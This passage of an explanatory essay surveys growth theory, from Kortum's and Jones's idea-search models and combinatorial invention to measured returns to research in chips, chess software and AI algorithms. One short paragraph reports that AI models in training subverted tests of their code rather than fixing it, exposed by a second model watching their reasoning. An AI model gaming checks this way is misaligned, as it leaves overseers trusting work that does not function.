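With a Pareto tail, productivity grows at the rate n/θ, where n is the growth rate of research. Firms keep paying for more and more research per patent because a patent becomes more valuable as the economy grows and the improved product sells in larger quantities.

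Kortum calibrated the model in several ways. American productivity growth of 1.3% to 2.0% a year, depending on the measure, implied a θ between 1.8 and 2.8. But even at 2.8, the model predicted that the share of the country's human capital going into research would be about four times the actual share. Statistical studies of how research affects productivity implied a θ of 10 or more. This matched the amount of research much better, but industrial research then accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth. Kortum also suggested that imitators might reduce inventors' profits, in which case we could infer little about θ from the small amount of research.

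### Jones's theorem and the cookbook

Economists usually explain the Pareto distributions of incomes and city sizes as results of growth, so Charles Jones found it odd to assume a Pareto distribution in order to explain growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proved a theorem that shows when growth can occur without this assumption.

Let Z be the record after N independent draws from any continuous distribution. Then P(Z) is the chance that the next draw will beat the record. By the theorem, N P(Z) converges to a standard exponential random variable as N increases, so the probability that N P(Z) exceeds any positive number m approaches e^(−m).

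This follows because P(Z) is above m/N only if all N draws fall below the level that a single draw exceeds with probability m/N. Each draw falls below that level with probability 1 − m/N, so all N do with probability (1 − m/N)^N, which approaches e^(−m) as N grows.

A standard exponential variable has an average of 1, so after N draws the chance that the next draw beats the record is about 1/N on average, though it varies with luck. After 1,000 draws, this chance has a 37% probability of being above 1 in 1,000 and a 5% probability of being above 3 in 1,000. The shape of the tail affects how large new records are, but not how often they occur.

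Jones then supposes that ideas are recipes. Each recipe can include or leave out any of M ingredients, so there are 2^M recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. With an exponential tail, the record is ln(2^M), or about 0.69 M. If the number of ingredients grows 5% a year, so does the record. The thin tail makes large improvements rare, but the number of draws rises fast enough to compensate.

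The next table shows how the record grows under different assumptions about the tail and the number of draws.

| Tail | Record after N draws | If N grows exponentially | If N = 2^M and M grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about √(2 ln N) | growth rate falls towards zero | exponential, at half the rate of M |
| Exponential | ln N | growth rate falls towards zero | exponential, at the rate of M |
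| Lognormal | about exp(√(2 ln N)) | growth rate falls towards zero | double-exponential |
| Pareto | N^(1/θ) | exponential | double-exponential |

Jones therefore replaces one assumption about the tail with another. Steady growth now requires a thin tail, which several familiar distributions have, but a heavier tail would make growth accelerate. The number of ingredients also has to grow exponentially. That number follows its own idea production function, with φ below 1, so long-run growth still depends on a growing number of researchers.

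Just 100 ingredients allow about 10^30 recipes, so it's hard to see how anyone could test them all. The economist George Akerlof reportedly raised a related objection to an early version of the idea, asking whether most combinations were like "chicken ice cream". Jones answers that researchers can dismiss such combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher has to examine only a constant number of record-breaking ideas per year.

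Jones also shows that for a constant number of researchers to produce steady exponential growth, as in Romer's model, the chance that a draw exceeds x must fall only as 1/ln x. One draw in 10 would then exceed 22,000, and one in 20 would exceed 485 million. He treats this as a mathematical illustration because it implies far larger differences between firms than economists observe.

### What patents reveal about the size of ideas

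Kortum's model predicts a constant number of patents per year when research grows steadily. The recipe model predicts a rising number, because each new idea brings a smaller percentage improvement, so maintaining growth takes more ideas. For a long time, patent counts fit Kortum's model better, with American inventors receiving about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received another 204,000 in the United States. Jones points out that in Kortum's model this rise would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which did not happen.

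The rise could reflect a change in what counts as a patent. The economist Zvi Griliches warned in *Patents* that patents are not a "constant-yardstick" measure of invention. In *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, Kortum and Lerner (1997) examined whether the specialised patent court that Congress created in 1982 had caused the rise. They found that the evidence didn't support this and attributed the rise to real innovation that followed changes in how firms managed research.

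Jones tries to avoid the problem by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number was far from constant, rising more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but it didn't grow at a steady exponential rate. It fell sharply during the Second World War, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002.

Recent data on firms also count against Kortum's mechanism, under which patents per researcher should fall as research grows steadily. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that patents per unit of research input have risen on average over the last four decades. They also find that, after accounting for growth in patents, firms' growth has declined. Together, these findings are roughly what we would expect if record-breaking ideas keep arriving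 but each one is a smaller percentage improvement, as in the recipe model. They could also mean that firms now patent more minor inventions.

The recipe model predicts that firms would eventually become almost equally productive. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best idea stays constant while both improve, so the leader's percentage advantage shrinks towards zero. Firms could then charge hardly more than their costs, which would leave little reward for innovation. Jones acknowledges that this prediction doesn't match the facts and that the model needs another explanation for the differences between firms.

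### From the tail index to the feedback exponent

To connect search with the feedback equations, let the knowledge stock A be the quality of the best technique. With a Pareto tail, A = N^(1/θ), or N = A^θ. Differentiating gives

dA/dt = (1/θ) (dN/dt) A^(1−θ).

If each researcher makes draws at a fixed rate, dN/dt is proportional to research input L. This gives the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − θ, so the tail index θ equals β, the strength of diminishing returns. If θ is 2, φ is −1, and doubling the quality of the best technique halves the absolute improvement per researcher.

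Now suppose search effort is proportional to A, as it might be if better technology paid for more laboratories. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2−θ), and the total feedback exponent is 2 − θ. If A starts at 1 and dN/dt = A, then:

- with θ equal to 2, dA/dt is always 1/2, so A grows in a straight line;
- with θ equal to 1, A grows exponentially;
- with θ equal to 1/2, dA/dt = 2 A^(3/2), and A is infinite at t = 1.

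Blow-up therefore requires θ to be below 1. The mean of a Pareto distribution is θ/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so the tail must be heavy enough to make the average quality of an idea infinite. The average of all the draws so far then keeps rising as the sample grows, because a few enormous successes dominate it. Doubling the number of draws more than doubles the record, and if the record determines how much people can search, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

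An exponential tail gives dA/dt = (dN/dt) e^(−A). If search effort rises with any fixed power of A, the factor e^(−A) eventually shrinks faster than effort grows, so there is no blow-up. In this case β equals 1 + A, so diminishing returns get stronger as the search proceeds.

Whether a tail is exponential or Pareto can depend on whether we measure efficiency directly or by its logarithm. If the logarithm of a technique's efficiency exceeds y with probability e^(−θy), an exponential tail, then the efficiency itself exceeds x with probability x^(−θ), a Pareto tail. So if chip speeds measured in powers of ten have an exponential tail, exponentially growing research should make speed grow exponentially, but if crop yields have that tail when measured in tonnes per hectare, it should raise them only linearly.

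The infinite-mean condition is correct only when we measure technology in units to which research effort is proportional. In general, growth blows up when η, the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1%, exceeds the tail index θ. Suppose θ is 1.5 and effort rises with the square of A, so η is 2. Growth then blows up even though the mean is finite. If we measured technology by A² instead, effort would be proportional to it, its tail index would be 0.75 and its mean would be infinite.

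Output per researcher can fall even if θ is low, or if the pool is not running out at all. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who can innovate only at the frontier and must otherwise catch up with what others have found. In a large community of N researchers, only a fraction 2/√(πN) of actions are innovations. That is about 11% for 100 researchers and 1.1% for 10,000, so a community a hundred times as large advances only ten times as fast.

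This corresponds to a λ of 1/2, without assuming that ideas become scarcer. But for a φ of 1 to fit the American record, λ would have to be far lower, about 0.06, so catching up may explain only part of the fall in output per researcher.

### How heavy the tail is

Researchers have tried to measure the tail using patent values. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked the holders of German patents from 1977 what their patents were worth. They included only patents that had lasted their full term. A few patents accounted for much of the total value, and a lognormal distribution fitted the high values better than a Pareto distribution did.

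In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) agreed that the distributions looked lognormal overall, but argued that the tails were heavier than a lognormal's. Using methods designed for extreme values, they estimated a tail index of about 0.6 to 1 from financial returns, including the licence income of Harvard's patents, and an index of 3 to 5 when they measured a patent's importance by how often later patents cited it.

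These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so if effort is proportional to A, the lower ones imply blow-up and the higher ones imply slowing growth. A lognormal tail would also rule out blow-up. It can resemble a Pareto tail over a limited range, but its effective index keeps rising farther into the tail, so progress would eventually slow even if it accelerated at first.

Neither estimate is a good measure of θ, because θ describes how much better one technique is than another, whereas a patent's value also depends on the size of its market. In Kortum's model, an inventor whose product is Y times as good as the next best keeps a share 1 − 1/Y of sales as profit. That share is 50% for a twofold improvement and can never exceed 100%, so even a very heavy tail of improvements wouldn't give profits a heavy tail. The large differences in patent values must come mostly from something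 other than the size of the improvements.

Rewards from innovation may be skewed partly because of chance events after the invention. *Uncertainty and the Size Distribution of Rewards from Innovation* (2000) simulates profits that rise and fall by random percentages each month, to see whether such processes could have produced the skew that earlier studies found. If they did, we could infer little from the distribution of profits about the distribution from which researchers drew their ideas. Measuring inventions by citations avoids the problem of market size, but nobody has shown that an invention with twice as many citations is twice as productive.

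The same uncertainty affects the recipe model. If the productivity of recipes had a tail as heavy as that of patent returns, combining ingredients would produce double-exponential growth, contrary to the historical record. The recipe model is therefore also consistent with that record only if patent values are a poor measure of productivity.

### Directed search and better tools

Researchers use theory and experience to decide what to test rather than drawing at random, and this can greatly increase the number of useful draws. But better selection doesn't necessarily change the tail index. Suppose a new method lets researchers discard 99% of candidates before testing, without losing any good ones. Each tested candidate is then 100 times as likely to exceed any given high level. If θ is 2, the record after a given number of tests becomes ten times as high, but further percentage improvements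 still get harder to find at the same rate.

The sugarcane data show a similar pattern. Purposeful crossing cut the number of seedlings per successful variety to between a fifth and a seventh of what the old programme needed, but within the new programme the number rose by half in ten years. An improvement in method boosts the search only once, so permanently offsetting diminishing returns would take a continuing series of improvements.

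Some discoveries improve the options being searched as well as the selection among them. In a later study of the Green Revolution's high-yielding crops, Evenson and Kislev (2005) repeat Griliches's description of hybridisation, the crossing technique behind modern maize, as the "invention of a method of invention". Breeders in each region still had to search for varieties that suited local conditions, but they were now searching among better plants.

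*Innovation as a search process*, a note on Kortum's model by the economist Peter Howitt, considers the extreme case of this possibility. Howitt objects that if the distribution never changes, researchers keep searching among the same old technologies even after the state of the art has improved. In his version, the lowest quality a researcher can draw rises in proportion to the quality of the best technique in use. Each draw then has the same chance of beating the best technique, so a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, as in Romer's model.

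Jones replies that the distribution of all possible technologies can stay fixed, because ideas become ingredients for later ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor.

Between a fixed distribution and one that keeps pace with technology, there is a range of intermediate cases. Let s be the percentage by which the lowest possible draw rises when A rises by 1%. The chance that a draw beats the record is then proportional to A^(−θ(1−s)), which gives

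β = θ(1 − s).

β equals θ when s is 0, as in the fixed search, and falls to 0 when s is 1, which makes φ equal to 1, as in Howitt's version. With a θ of 2, an s above 0.5 brings β below 1, and growth blows up if research effort is proportional to A. Growth can therefore blow up without a heavy tail with infinite mean if discoveries improve the pool quickly enough.

Data on research and productivity growth can't separate θ from s, because steady growth depends only on their combined effect, β. Kortum's productivity figures imply a range of 1.8 to 2.8, which is best read as an estimate of β for the post-war United States. That estimate already includes any help researchers got from better tools. If future tools improve the pool faster relative to technology in use, β will be lower than that estimate even if the tail is just as thin.

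## Combining old ideas into new ones

A discovery can also enlarge the pool that researchers search, because it gives them one more idea to combine with those they already have. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas form 45 pairs and 100 ideas form 4,950. If combinations can be of any size, there are 2^n of them, counting single ideas and the empty combination, which gives 1,024 for 10 ideas and about 10^80 for 266.

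The most direct argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Let A be the number of existing ideas. If a fixed fraction of all pairs turned into new ideas each year, the yearly increase in A would be proportional to A², which is hyperbolic growth. If a fixed fraction of all combinations did, the increase would be proportional to 2^A, which is Moravec's first equation, dW/dt = exp(W), apart from constants. In both cases the number of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date, so anyone who believes that new ideas are combinations of old ones has to explain why growth has been so steady.

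### Weitzman's hybrids

The economist Martin Weitzman offered an explanation. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get new ones and can then cross those in turn. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in two steps. The number of new hybrids, H, is the number of pairs that exist now but did not exist one period ago:

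H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t − 1)), where C(A) = A(A − 1)/2.

A hybrid is only a possible idea. It becomes a useful one with probability π, which depends on how much researchers spend on developing it. If the economy spends a share s of its output Y on research, each hybrid gets sY/H, and

new useful ideas = H × π(sY/H).

The economist Matt Clancy gives an example in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that starts with 100 ideas. Testing a pair of ideas costs $1 million, and 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. The table shows seven rounds of the example, with the number of ideas rounded down to a whole number.

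| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all | Useful ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion | 1.5 million, if anyone could pay |

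American national output was $21 trillion in 2020. Round 5 would cost less than a tenth of that, and round 6 would cost seven times that output. The number of pairs available to test therefore limits progress up to round 5, after which the limit is the money to test them.

Even with unlimited money, the stock in the example doesn't become infinite at a finite date. In the later rounds, a stock of A grows to about A²/200, so the logarithm of A/200 doubles each round. If every round takes the same time, the stock grows double-exponentially.

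The acceleration also depends on having enough ideas to begin with. Researchers test each pair only once, so a new idea adds only its pairs with existing ideas. At a success rate of 1%, those pairs yield more than one further idea only if there are already more than about 100 ideas. Starting from 40 ideas, researchers would find 7 more, then 3, then 1, and stop at 51.

### Why growth settles to an exponential

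As hybrids multiply, spending per hybrid falls towards zero. For very small amounts, the chance of success is nearly proportional to spending, so π(x) is about bx, where b is a constant. Then

H × π(sY/H) ≈ H × b × sY/H = b s Y.

H cancels out, so the number of useful ideas depends only on the research budget. In Clancy's example, each useful idea costs $100 million regardless of how many pairs remain untested. If output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, doubling the stock doubles the research that can be funded, and growth is exponential. In the idea production function, φ is 0 and λ and η are both 1, so the total feedback exponent φ + λη is 1.

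That exponent requires b to stay constant as knowledge accumulates. Clancy notes that, in Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop altogether if ideas get harder to combine and can become infinite if they get easier to combine.

Weitzman took the research share s as given. Tsur and Zemel determined it within the model and found that in a growing economy the share becomes constant in the long run. If an economy starts with too little capital, research may never become worth funding, and the economy then stagnates.

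The model shares the weakness that Jones found in Romer's, because its long-run growth rate, in Tsur and Zemel's restatement, rises with the size of the workforce. If capital earns a third of national income, doubling the workforce raises the growth rate by 59%. The American population grew more than sixfold between 1870 and the 1990s, which should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate barely changed. Weitzman's argument therefore explains why an explosion of possible ideas need not cause an explosion of growth, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed steady as the population rose.

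### The adjacent possible

Another group of models has no research budget at all. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give the example of the Space Shuttle, which nobody could have built before the development of rockets. If M is the number of different items in existence, the equation is

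M(t + 1) = M(t) + the sum over i of α_i × (the number of ways to choose i items from M(t)).

The number α_i is the probability that a given combination of i items produces a new item in one period. It falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. Some versions also remove a fraction of existing items each period to account for obsolescence, such as when cars replaced carriages and put harness shops out of business.

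In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) start with two items and suppose that every combination of two or more produces a new one. The number of items then grows from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38 in successive steps. Lowering the probability that a combination succeeds delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. The explosion comes after 85 steps with a probability of 0.01 and after 7,800 with 0.0001.

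Steel and colleagues use a random version in which items arrive one at a time. In their main example there are 10 items at the start and α_i is 0.01^i, which makes new items arrive at an average rate of 1.01^M − 1. Their formula gives these average times:

| Items | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 67.4 | 128.8 | 181.0 | 218.7 | 237.5 | 241.6 | 241.7 |

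The first three doublings take about 67, 61 and 52 units of time, so early growth is close to exponential. With only 10 items, 96% of new items are modifications of a single existing one, and these alone would make the stock grow about 1% per unit of time. With 200 items, less than a third of new items are modifications and most are combinations. On an ordinary chart the curve looks flat for most of its length and then turns almost vertical.

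Cortês and colleagues studied a version in which modifications are much more common than combinations. Its early growth is so close to exponential that it gives essentially no warning of the explosion.

The number of items, M, becomes infinite in finite time only if the model uses continuous time. In Cortês and colleagues' simplest version, each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the wait for the next item at least halves each time. If the process moves in fixed steps, each step adds a finite number of items and M stays finite, although it soon grows faster than any double exponential.

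Removing old items doesn't produce steady growth either. When Steel and colleagues removed 1% of items per unit of time, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and the other three died out. They also proved that every run must eventually do one or the other. This is a serious problem if the equation is meant to describe the modern economy, which has grown at a fairly constant rate for 150 years. The equation could fit only if that period were an early phase before an explosion.

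### What the equation fits

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. People have modified and combined tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and in the model this is certain to lead to a takeoff eventually. They conclude that historians don't need a special cause, such as English institutions or Calvinism, and that the takeoff could have happened in another place or century. They combined the equation with a standard model of output and calibrated it to world output from AD 1 to 2015. The combined model reproduces the long flat stretch and the sudden rise.

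This is weak evidence that combination caused the rise. The model takes population from historical estimates, and population grew more than fortyfold over the period. In the model, that alone would raise output about fortyfold. Koppl and colleagues also didn't count any goods. They chose the number of kinds of goods in AD 1 to make the curve fit, and both 50 and 88 worked. But Steel and colleagues suggest that people in Mesopotamia already had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier.

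In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) fit the equation to more kinds of data, but with a different rule of combination for each. They allow combinations of any size for lists of milestones running from the first stars to the internet, but only pairs for world population. They give reasons for each choice, but they already knew which curve each rule had to produce. The fits are therefore better evidence that the equation is flexible than that it is right. They themselves consider it almost impossible to estimate a reliable singularity date from such data.

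Of the series Bellina and colleagues study, patents are the most relevant, and the number of US patents has grown exponentially, with no sign of a singularity. They treat each patent as a combination of the technology codes that examiners use to classify inventions. In their data the number of codes grew linearly until 1980, which makes the number of patents grow exponentially. Patents don't add to the stock of codes in this model, so there is no feedback loop to produce a singularity.

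Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, looked at the codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010. 77% of patents combined at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870, which doesn't match the straight line that Bellina and colleagues found. The explanation of exponential patenting therefore seems to depend on how one counts the codes.

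For almost two centuries, about 60% of patents have introduced a new combination of codes, while the rest have reused an old one. The share with new combinations should have fallen if inventors had been running out of them. The roughly 161,000 codes now in use can form 13 billion pairs, and inventors have used only a tiny part of the possible combinations. This fits the later stage of Weitzman's model, in which untested combinations are plentiful and something else limits progress.

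Obsolescence could also prevent an explosion. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) supposes that inventors gradually stop using old inventions. If inventors combined only the latest 10,000 inventions, for example, there would always be about 50 million pairs to try. Inventions would arrive at a constant rate, so the total would grow linearly.

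If old inventions lose their usefulness more slowly, the outcome depends on how slowly. Solé and colleagues assume that an invention's usefulness is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of later inventions. When inventors combine k inventions at a time, the total feedback exponent is k(1 − γ). When they combine pairs, the number of inventions becomes infinite at a finite date if γ is below 1/2 and grows more slowly than exponentially if γ is above 1/2.

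### The cost of finding good combinations

All these models count ideas, but some ideas are more useful than others. Clancy points out that the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than the candle, rather than because it gave people a second source of light. When quality varies, progress may be only exponential even if the number of combinations grows faster than exponentially, as in Jones's recipe model when the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail.

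In Jones's model, researchers can dismiss bad recipes without paying to test them, and Clancy shows that this assumption matters a great deal. If every test costs money, an exponentially growing budget buys only an exponentially growing number of tests, which is too few for steady growth when the tail is thin. Weitzman avoids this problem by assuming that each dollar always yields the same number of useful ideas, and Jones avoids it by assuming that sorting is free. Steady growth needs one of these assumptions, and there is little direct evidence for either.

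Cheaper testing in Weitzman's model prolongs explosive growth and raises the long-run growth rate. Suppose the cost of a test in Clancy's example falls from $1 million to $10,000. Round 6 becomes affordable at $1.5 trillion, but round 7 has 1.2 trillion untested pairs and would cost $12,000 trillion. Cutting the cost a hundredfold therefore adds only one more round of explosive growth. After that, growth is exponential again but much faster, because each dollar spent on testing yields a hundred times as many useful ideas. If capital earns a third of national income and the shares of output going to research and investment don't change, the long-run growth rate is about 22 times as high.

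Growth would become infinite only if testing took fewer and fewer resources as knowledge accumulated. If each doubling of knowledge reduced the resources needed per test by even a small fixed percentage, the total feedback exponent would be above 1.

Artificial intelligence might reduce the work by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model this possibility with drug discovery and materials science in mind, and find that better prediction could speed up discovery. According to Clancy, they doubt that it could do so forever, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any machine to search. That argument is weaker for a machine with a model of why some combinations work, because it could rule out most combinations without examining each one.

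*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds a cost of validating and selecting ideas that rises with the number of ideas. Growth accelerates without bound if new ideas arrive fast enough to outweigh this cost, but not if the cost rises faster than the number of ideas.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that evaluation is not keeping up, because AI can do more and more work while checking that work still depends on human attention and institutions. Automated checks can also fail. In one example, AI models in training learned to subvert the tests of their code instead of fixing the code, and this was visible only because a second model monitored their reasoning. Checks that can be subverted in this way would let more ideas pass without increasing the number that work.

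## Measured returns to research in the economy, chips and software

In all these models, growth depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists estimate this by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research behind it grows.

### From researchers and growth to β

Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. In the idea production function with λ equal to 1, it is proportional to A^(−β). If research productivity halves when A doubles, β is 1, and if it falls to a quarter, β is 2. Rearranging the earlier formula for steady growth, g = λn/(1 − φ), gives

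β = λ × (growth rate of research input) / (growth rate of A)

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of research input).

The estimates of β for chips, crops and the whole economy assume that λ is 1.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for the American economy and for particular products, industries and firms. In their best-known case, Moore's law, the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years (35% a year, compounded continuously), but by the mid-2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is 6.7% a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5.

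For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates from Bloom and colleagues' data that A grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew 5.15% a year. Dividing research growth by productivity growth gives a β of 3.7, and the inverse gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a slightly different calculation and get a β of 3.1 and an r of 0.32.

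Research input grew at similar rates for chips and the economy, yet the economy's β is about fifteen times as large, because β measures how much harder research becomes with each doubling of A, not with each year. Maintaining the same growth rate takes about 15% more researchers when chip density doubles (2^0.2 is 1.15), and 8.6 times as many when the economy's productivity doubles. But chip density doubled every two years, and productivity takes about half a century to double, so the number of researchers needed rose at a similar pace in both.

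The two values of r imply that permanently doubling research input eventually raises chip density 32-fold but the economy's productivity by only 25%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of units. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful to the economy. If usefulness rose with the 0.1 power of transistor density, usefulness would grow 3.5% a year, and the same research would give a β of 1.9. The β for crops is closer to that of the whole economy. For maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by about 5% a year while yields grew 1% to 2% a year, so β is between about 2.5 and 5.

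Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The objection is fair for chips, where the absolute gain in density per researcher rose enormously. But for the whole economy, even the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about twelve between 1948 and 2014, because productivity rose about 2.5-fold while research input rose about 30-fold.

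### What the researcher counts leave out

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers in the whole economy by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education, so that higher pay isn't counted as more research. But graduates of 2015 were very different from graduates of 1949, and people who join a growing profession may be less productive than those already in it. If they are, effective research input grew more slowly than the estimate, and r is higher than 0.32.

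It's also hard to decide whose research to include. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the price of lighting because it had fallen through work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a data series covering all that research. The same problem could affect chips, which benefit from advances in optics, chemistry and software. If an estimate ignores growing help from other fields, too much of the progress is attributed to the counted researchers and r is too high.

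The output measure has similar problems, because total factor productivity includes changes unrelated to new ideas. If workers and capital moved to more productive firms, for example, productivity would rise without any discovery, and the estimate of r would again be too high.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the data show any effect of research on productivity. They fitted the idea production function with random fluctuations added. When they constrained the model so that more research speeds up progress, they got an r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. But they could not rule out a λ of zero, meaning that research input has no effect (p = 0.13), though this doesn't make it likely that research is useless. Research and productivity rose so smoothly together that the 66 yearly observations were worth only about three for separating λ from β. The estimate of β therefore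 rests on a prior belief that research drives productivity and that this particular count is a good measure of research.

Research productivity could also have fallen for reasons other than the difficulty of ideas. Suppose that paperwork, poorly chosen grants or slower adoption of inventions cut the growth each researcher produced by 2% a year. With the growth rates of 1.41% and 5.15%, β would then be 2.2 instead of 3.7. Both explanations fit a smooth record, because knowledge accumulates as time passes. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research input have risen while firms get less growth from their patents, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in turning inventions into growth. Even so, β stays well above zero unless the other causes account for almost the entire fall.

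### Chess engines and other software

For software, A usually stands for efficiency. If a new program does the same job with half the computing, A has doubled.

Erdil and colleagues' best software data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing, counting every 100 points as roughly a halving of the computing needed. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. Unlike the series for the whole economy, these two series did not move closely together, so they could estimate both exponents. λ was 0.39 and β was 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

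Stockfish also shows that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading r. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The division is reliable only after growth has settled to its long-run rate. According to the fitted exponents, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so most of the observed growth was temporary.

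For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing papers in each field. They combined these with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the exponents.

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
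| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a form of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it relies on the roughest of the four doubling times. That estimate combines the usual two years for Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The ranges also assume that the equation is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues used subject labels in a publication database to choose which authors to count, and they warn that other choices would change the results.

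Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson nevertheless argued in 2025 that r for AI software may well be above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are weaker than most people realise. They seem right, since a central estimate of 1.4 from a single average growth rate is weak evidence that r is above 1. But the estimate also gives no reason to think r is as low as it is in the whole economy.

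### The pace of algorithmic progress in AI

AI algorithms have improved much faster than chess programs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, or a doubling every four and a half months. It puts many tests of AI models on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

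Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than most outsiders had estimated.

These figures show that A is growing quickly, but r also depends on how quickly research input is growing. If research input also rose sixfold a year, simple division would give an r of 1, and if it only doubled, r would be 2.6. Kaplan's comparison of better algorithms with larger training runs doesn't measure how much research the better algorithms took.

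Larger training runs can also inflate measured algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson explains that many algorithms help more when developers train larger models. In an invented example, a new design saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. Someone who measures the benefit after training runs have grown for years will count the fourfold gain, although much of it came from the extra computing. The same discovery would be worth far less if computing stopped growing.

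Davidson gives another invented example to show how large the error might be. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But at 10^25 operations, the new algorithms would have shown only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson considers this kind of error small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In the example, though, it lowers r by about a quarter, enough to bring an estimate of 1.3 down to 1. Companies could show how large the error really is by publishing the results of running new algorithms at the old scale.

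The estimate also depends on which abilities researchers measure. Kaplan reports pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Loss therefore misses improvements from this later training. Those improvements may be large, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which get much of their ability from the later training.

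### Separating researchers from their computers

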